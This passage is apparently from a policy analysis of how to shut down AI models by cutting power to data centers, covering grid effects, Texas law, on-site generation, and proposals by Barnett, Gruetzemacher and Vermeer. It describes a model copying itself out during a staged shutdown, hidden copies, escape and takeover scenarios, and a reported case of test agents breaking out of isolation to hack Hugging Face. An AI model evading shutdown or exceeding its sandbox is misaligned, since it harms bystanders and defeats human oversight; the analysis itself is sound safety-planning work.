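| Whole site at once | 1,070 MW | 0.16 Hz per second | None |
| One building a minute | 134 MW | 0.02 Hz per second | 7 minutes |
| One building every five minutes | 134 MW | 0.02 Hz per second | 35 minutes |

Power stations start reducing their output within seconds, so the frequency wouldn't keep rising at its initial rate. But they need some time to adjust, which a gradual shutdown gives them.

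NERC wants utilities to agree with large customers on ramp rates for connecting and reconnecting, but it doesn't specify a rate. The 2026 accident gives a rough yardstick for how gradual a shutdown should be. PJM absorbed about 3,800 MW in nine minutes, or about 420 MW a minute. Shutting down one Abilene building a minute would be about a third of that rate. The Texas grid may need a slower pace because it is smaller than PJM's and has weaker links to its neighbours.

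Shutting the site down slowly gives the model more time. If the operator shuts off one building a minute, a model that serves users would get the equivalent of another three and a half minutes of the whole site's computing. With five-minute gaps, it would get 17 and a half minutes. That is long enough to send a copy of itself elsewhere over a fast connection. An operator worried about this should cut the network links before the power.

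A staged cut may also be less gradual than planned. If one training run fills all eight buildings, shutting down the first building leaves the chips in the other seven waiting, and waiting chips usually use much less power. Most of the site's demand could disappear in the first minute. Cutting the network would have a similar effect on inference, because no new requests would arrive.

Developers already deal with a milder version of this problem. Because chips in a training run speed up and pause together, some data centers run meaningless calculations to keep power demand steady (Malik, 2026, *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*). An operator could stop the model, keep the chips busy with such calculations, and then wind them down over ten minutes. This works only if the operator still trusts its software.

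Restarting a large site takes as much care as shutting it down. If a gigawatt of demand returns all at once, it pulls down the grid's frequency and voltage, and power stations may still be recovering from the earlier drop in demand.

### Texas has already planned to switch data centers off

Texas passed a law on large electricity customers in 2025, Senate Bill 6. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that it could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when a winter storm left millions of homes without power while nearby industrial sites kept running. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* provides for three ways to reduce a large site's demand:

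| Measure | Sites covered | Who gives the order | What the site must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced cut during a shortage | Customers on high-voltage lines, connected after 31 December 2025 | The local utility, once it has to cut off customers to save the grid | Reduce its demand, using equipment installed before it was connected |
| Backup order | New or expanded connections above 75 MW, with backup for at least half of the site's demand | ERCOT, through the utility, after it has used nearly all its other options | Run on its own generators or reduce demand |
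| Paid reduction | Volunteers using at least 75 MW | ERCOT, with at least 24 hours' notice | Stay reduced until the emergency ends |

Utility Dive's account also gives a 75 MW minimum for the forced cuts, but that part of the law doesn't contain one.

The forced cuts exempt critical natural gas facilities, because power stations may need their gas. They also exempt "critical load industrial" customers, which are, broadly, industrial sites that would become dangerous without power. A data center holding a hospital's records would probably not qualify, because the danger would be at the hospital. The paid scheme excludes customers that already cut back when prices rise or take part in another such service.

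Abilene may fall on both sides of the cut-off date. Its 200 MW substation dates from 2022, and the first building was running in September 2025, but Epoch AI judged the 1 GW substation still unfinished in mid-January 2026. The law doesn't specify whether "interconnected" refers to the date when each substation was ready. If it does, the utility must be able to cut power to most of the site, but the requirement doesn't cover the oldest part.

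Senate Bill 6 shows that a government can require sites to accept remotely ordered power cuts as a condition of connecting to the grid, and can settle in advance who gives the order and who is exempt. The bill does not address how AI models behave, so an official who wanted to cut power to a dangerous model would need some other legal authority.

But reducing a data center's demand on the grid may not stop its computers. During a shortage, it makes no difference to ERCOT whether the data center shuts down or switches to its own generators, and the backup order explicitly allows either. Losing a gigawatt of demand helps the grid during a shortage, but on an ordinary day it creates a surplus that somebody has to absorb.

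### On-site gas and batteries

Abilene's gas turbines can supply 360 MW. Suppose they are running at full output and the grid provides the other 710 MW. What happens next depends on where the operator makes the cut:

- If the utility opens the grid connection, the grid loses 710 MW of demand. Two of the eight buildings could keep running on gas.
- If Crusoe, the site's operator, cuts the power to all the halls and stops the turbines at the same time, the grid still loses only 710 MW, and all the computers stop.
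- If Crusoe cuts the power to the halls but the turbines keep running and send their output to the grid, the surplus is the full 1,070 MW.

The last case may be impossible at a site whose generators aren't allowed to export. NERC asks utilities to test the automatic controls that enforce that ban.

Abilene may get more gas turbines. Cleanview counts about 1,180 MW that Crusoe has ordered or installed. All of it could be for Abilene, though some may be for the plant Crusoe is building for Microsoft next door. With that much gas power, OpenAI's eight buildings could run without the grid, so disconnecting them would shock the grid but wouldn't shut them down.

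A private gas plant reportedly powers some of the Colossus buildings in Memphis. If the plant has no link to the grid, shutting those buildings down wouldn't disturb the grid, but the electricity company couldn't cut their power either. Someone would have to stop the turbines, close the gas supply or cut the power inside the building. According to Epoch AI, the turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state line in Mississippi, so an order from a Tennessee official might not apply to them, though it could apply to the computers.

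These arrangements aren't rare. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that on-site gas will supply about a quarter of the power at the sites Anthropic has contracted for. The group campaigns on data-center pollution, but its estimate covers named sites and it has published its data.

Batteries can make the drop in demand more gradual. One of Malik's unnamed sources said that turbines at Colossus had cracked, and that the site had batteries to even out swings in demand. In a shutdown, a large enough battery could start charging when the computers stopped, then gradually draw less power. To turn an instant loss of 1,070 MW into a steady ten-minute decline, it would have to absorb the full 1,070 MW at first and store a total of about 90 megawatt-hours (1,070 MW × 1/6 hour ÷ 2). The model could then stop at once while the grid still had ten minutes to adjust. Epoch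 AI's timeline mentions a battery facility at Colossus 2 but not its size.

The same battery can also keep the chips running after grid power is cut, so staff would need to disconnect it from the data halls while keeping it connected to the grid. Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta lacks the usual backup power for its AI chips, so it would be easier to stop, but the grid would have to absorb nearly all of the sudden drop in demand.

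### Who shares the wires

A site's neighbour loses power only if the cut is upstream of where the neighbour's own supply branches off. Abilene's two substations have little capacity beyond what the eight buildings need, so opening the breakers there probably wouldn't cut off anyone else. Public evidence on Colossus 2 in Memphis covers turbines, batteries and cooling, but doesn't show whether a substation or feeder also serves homes or factories.

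Data centers and power plants share grid connections often enough that utilities plan for it. NERC wants utilities to warn power plant owners before testing a new data center that uses the same connection point as their plant or is electrically close to it. An operator planning to shut down a data center would need the same list of plants.

A separate feeder also doesn't protect a neighbour from changes in voltage. When a single line failed in Virginia in July 2026, data centers across the area disconnected from the grid in two waves. The first wave changed the voltage, which caused the second.

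## What shutdown plans assume about where AI runs

Cutting power to a data center stops an AI model only if the model is running there. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several ways to stop a dangerous AI, based on different assumptions about where it would be running. Some are designed for an AI in a few known data centers. Others are designed for copies on computers all over the world, in which case shutting down a dedicated campus would not protect anyone.

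### When the chips are in known places

In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues write that an AI confined to data centers would be relatively simple to shut down, at least technically. If it had spread to personal computers, they aren't sure that anyone could shut it down. For that case, they suggest studying measures such as switching off parts of the power grid and disabling electronics over a wide area, either of which would harm far more people than closing a data hall.

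Before anyone can shut down an AI, they have to find it, for example from its internet address. In the optimistic case, it has reached only a few data centers that are easy to locate. In the pessimistic case, many copies are running on home computers or hijacked machines, and finding them all may be impossible. Barnett and colleagues suggest slowing the spread by having cloud providers and online financial services check their customers' identities more strictly.

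Even the optimistic case, shutting down a dedicated campus, could be harder than it sounds. In Abilene, where one company uses all the chips, staff would have to cut power from gas turbines as well as the grid. If one Fairwater campus were shut down, a training run there could continue at another.

Barnett and colleagues propose gathering AI chips in a small number of secure, registered data centers to make AI easier to find. Inspectors would visit to check the chips, and governments would monitor them continuously, perhaps with tamper-resistant cameras. They judge that the inspections and monitoring need no new technology, but that gathering the chips would take significant effort.

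The proposal is meant to make AI chips easier to track and control, so it wouldn't necessarily protect other services from a shutdown. Fewer of them would be affected if a government moved the chips out of shared data halls and onto AI-only campuses. But if it registered a few existing cloud regions and moved the chips there, more AI would run in the same facilities as bank and hospital systems.

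Concentrating the chips at fewer sites could also make a shutdown worse for the model's own users. Suppose a developer serves its users from ten equal sites and its chips are 80% busy. If one site closes, the other nine can handle every request. If the same chips are split equally between two sites and one closes, the other can handle only 50 of every 80 requests, so 37.5% go unanswered.

Barnett and colleagues would monitor data centers above a set computing capacity. A small cluster in a shared building, such as SpaceXAI's in Atlanta, might fall below that limit and still be able to run a trained model. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, but only if the most capable models haven't already spread and dangerous work still needs a lot of computing. As developers learn to do more with fewer chips, it becomes less safe to assume that a dangerous model must be in a large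 data center.

Another plan would stop the production of new AI chips and leave existing sites alone. That wouldn't cut off any bank or hospital, but it also wouldn't stop a model that was already running.

### Stopping an AI and keeping it stopped

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment from threat neutralization. Containment takes away the resources the AI needs to operate. Neutralization removes the AI itself, so that it doesn't come back when people restore those resources.

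He lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. They are roughly in order of how much damage shutting each one down would do. An AI might survive in one area with only some of these. He then sorts containment measures into three classes.

| Class | What people shut down | Expected harm to society |
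|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | No significant restriction of critical infrastructure |
| 1 | Computing clusters, cloud regions, parts of the network, robots | Severe economic damage, possibly broken supply chains |
| 2 | Power and production over a wide area | Disrupted medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people |

These classes depend on how much infrastructure goes down, which is only a rough guide to who gets hurt. Closing one mixed cloud building is a Class 0 measure, even if a hospital keeps its records there. Closing both New Carlisle and Abilene goes beyond a single facility but would probably stop few machines belonging to unrelated businesses.

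Gruetzemacher also expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An incident too big for one data center would probably involve many copies of an AI or many systems acting together, so he thinks closing two or three sites is unlikely to be enough. But developers already routinely run one model on several campuses. To stop every copy of Claude, operators would have to act in Tennessee, Indiana and Mississippi, and probably in several cloud regions, even if the model had never tried to escape. The more of those sites that are AI-only, the less the shutdown would harm other businesses.

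Neutralization could take much longer than containment. A power cut leaves the model's files on the disks, so the same system can start again if staff turn the power back on. An AI that was working against its operators might also have hidden copies elsewhere. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centers restart in a "safe mode", in which engineers can look for remaining problems before normal work resumes.

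This delay strengthens the case for separate sites. In the invented example of the mixed hall, the neighbours lost $2.3 million in ten hours, or $230,000 an hour. At that rate, a two-week search would cost them about $77 million. The real figure would be lower, because many tenants would move to other data centers, as most of Amazon's Gulf customers did. But the hall's owner would face growing pressure to restore power before the search was finished. Keeping a single-user campus off would put that pressure only on the developer and its users.

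Gruetzemacher recommends automatic shutoffs for accidents, such as AI systems reacting to each other faster than people can follow. These would work like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, and if a shutoff fails, it should fail by disconnecting the system. For an AI that is deliberately resisting control, he prefers increasingly severe steps. Officials would keep each step in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone.

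Automatic shutoffs will sometimes react to a false alarm. On a single-user campus, the developer bears most of the loss. In a hall shared with other customers, a false alarm also stops their computers, so the operator has a reason to make the trigger less sensitive, and it might then miss a real emergency.

### When there is no site to close

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that an AI has already spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens the survival of the US government or people's well-being on a huge scale. Vermeer, who works at the research organisation RAND, deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers. But he writes that if officials can identify specific targets, they might cut the power to a group of data centers or a whole region instead of using one of his global options.

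The most destructive of these plans is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering the mainland United States with a strong enough pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack. The pulse might also fail to destroy the machines running the AI. A metal-sided building without windows reduces it about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The power grid is more exposed, so households could lose electricity while many of the AI's chips survived.

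A global internet shutdown would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. It would also disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and the systems that run factories and utilities, and people would have to search for the remaining copies without the internet. The internet has no central switch, and Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect all of it in time to help.

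His last option is to release other AI programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Such programs are still speculative and could also get out of control. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a situation matters most.

Once officials turn to measures like these, it no longer matters whether a bank's computers are in a separate building from the AI. A dedicated campus can help only before the AI spreads, by making it easier to decide on a local shutdown.

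*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) also describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Officials would benefit from practising for an emergency confined to one or two campuses too, since a quick decision about those campuses might prevent a global emergency.

### The shutdown duty that California rejected

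California's Senate Bill 1047 would have barred developers from training the most expensive AI models until they could promptly stop the training and every copy or modified version of the model under their control. When shutting a model down, they would also have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the resources a customer was using for such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*).

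The bill didn't require a separate site, so a company in a shared cloud region could have complied by using software that ended the developer's jobs, provided the software worked. The duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so it wouldn't have covered a stolen model running under somebody else's account.

The clause on critical infrastructure referred to disruption from shutting down the model itself, so it was mainly about people who depend on the model, such as a power company that uses it to manage its network. A hospital whose servers were in the same hall as the model's fits that wording less well. The developer only had to take the risk into account, so it could still have gone ahead with a shutdown that caused some disruption.

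Later American laws include neither duty. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. A company may include a shutdown procedure in its safety plan, but neither law requires the full-shutdown capability that SB 1047 described.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer. Druzin and colleagues point to its requirement for a way to deactivate AI systems safely, although they consider its practical value debatable. The requirement applies to "high-risk" uses, such as AI that helps decide whom to hire, and covers stopping one product in a safe state. It doesn't cover how the owner of a data center could cut off a model without disrupting the other services running there.

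### Data centers as targets

Governments may also want to stop a rival country's AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one country tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea that no country would start a nuclear war it could not survive. Sabotage could range from secretly interfering with a training run to bombing data centers. They hope the threat alone would discourage countries from seeking such power.

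To keep deterrence between rival AI powers stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends placing AI infrastructure far from population centers. It also recommends that countries be open about what happens in their data centers and say in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation.

Building a data center far from a city reduces the number of people a bomb might kill or injure. But if the site also holds the servers of a country's banks, an attack could still stop payments hundreds of miles away, much as the drone strikes in the Gulf did. Colossus 1 is the opposite case, because it runs only AI but is in a city. New Carlisle probably limits both kinds of harm, since Amazon built it on farmland and Anthropic seems to be its only AI customer.

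Even an AI-only site can have tenants who aren't the target of a shutdown. An attack on Colossus 2 to stop Grok would also destroy chips that Anthropic rents for Claude. Secretly interfering with one training run might spare the other tenants, as long as the interference didn't spread through shared equipment or software.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace. Countries would have to be able to see and interfere with each other's AI projects. They probably can now, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would also have to keep out terrorists while still letting in rival governments. Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures and rate the risk of war in this one as high.

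They would rather governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to jointly halt dangerous AI work. They think it would carry a low risk of war but be difficult to set up. It would also work best if the chips were in known places. But under an international agreement, each government could shut down the sites in its own territory, so nobody would need to bomb them.

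Separating AI from other computing could make an attack more likely, because a rival might be more willing to strike a remote AI campus if doing so would kill few people and leave the banks running. A government that feared such an attack could put its most important chips in a busy cloud region, where the other tenants would serve as a shield. Rules about where AI chips can be located would therefore need inspections, and governments may be reluctant to let rivals inspect sites that those rivals might one day attack.

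### Does a cheaper shutdown make action more likely?

Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they expect the damage to be manageable. He wants governments to prepare supplies of food, medicine and power for this reason, but the argument applies equally to separate AI sites. He also thinks that the bar for each class of measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure would cause. A simple version of that rule is:

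lowest probability that justifies a shutdown = damage from the shutdown ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose an alarm suggests that a model is about to cause $100 million of harm, which a ten-hour shutdown would prevent. The table uses the earlier invented losses for the other tenants and adds different losses for the model's own users. It leaves out the developer's losses.

| What goes down | Model's users lose nothing | Model's users lose $20 million | Model's users lose $80 million |
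|---|---|---|---|
| Single-user campus | Any suspicion | 20% | 80% |
| Mixed hall | 2% | 22% | 82% |
| Whole shared region | 22% | 42% | Never worth it |

If few people depend on the model, shutting down a separate campus is much less disruptive than closing a shared cloud region. An official could act on a weak warning instead of waiting for stronger evidence, which might save hours in a fast-moving emergency. The threat of a shutdown also becomes more believable. Gruetzemacher suggests this might deter an AI from trying to take control, but that is speculative because it assumes the AI weighs such risks and cares whether it fails.

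A dedicated campus has almost no advantage over a mixed hall when users stand to lose $80 million, because a separate building doesn't protect a company whose fraud checks or customer service stop when the model does. The few studies of such losses found that they were modest, but most were done when people relied on AI less.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. It adds that handing work to AI doesn't by itself mean losing control, because people may still be able to replace the system or reverse the decision. A bank that keeps a second model, or enough trained staff to do the checks, loses less in a shutdown wherever the chips are. For a widely used model, preparations like these could reduce the disruption from a shutdown more than moving the chips would.

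### The break-in at Hugging Face

Another objection to relying on separate sites is that the AI may not stay on its own site. Vox points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run in multiple data centers, and suggests that stopping a rogue AI might mean shutting down all or much of the internet. But a developer that still controls its model can disable it without going that far. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone within hours of the government's order, although several cloud companies were selling it. Wider measures become relevant only if there are copies the developer can't reach.

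An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence of how well a site's boundary contains AI. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated, but from 11 to 13 July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Hugging Face was a bystander that the agents harmed over a network. They could do this without Hugging Face sharing a hall, a power line or a cloud account with OpenAI, so giving OpenAI's chips their own campus would not have prevented the harm.

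The break-in is weaker evidence that a power cut would have failed. If the model was still running only on chips that OpenAI controlled, which seems likely, cutting their power would have stopped the agents from taking new steps, though it might not have stopped programs the agents had already started on other machines. Sienicki and Sienicki warn more generally that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't establish the whole sequence. Running a large model unnoticed on another company's systems is much harder than breaking into them.

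Any harm that continues after the shutdown also raises the percentages in the table. If half of the $100 million of harm would happen anyway, the shutdown prevents only $50 million, and every percentage doubles. Closing a shared region would then require a 44% chance that the alarm was real, even if the model's users lost nothing.

The delay in identifying the source was a bigger problem in July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. During the attack, nobody at Hugging Face could have told an electricity company or a landlord which building to switch off. Even a well-separated campus is of little use in an emergency if its operator doesn't know that the emergency started there.

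For tests like this one, a separate network would have been more useful than a separate power supply. A developer can run its riskiest tests on machines with no physical connection to the outside, so that an agent that gets past the software restrictions still can't reach anyone. This wouldn't work for the machines that run ChatGPT, because customers have to reach them over the internet.
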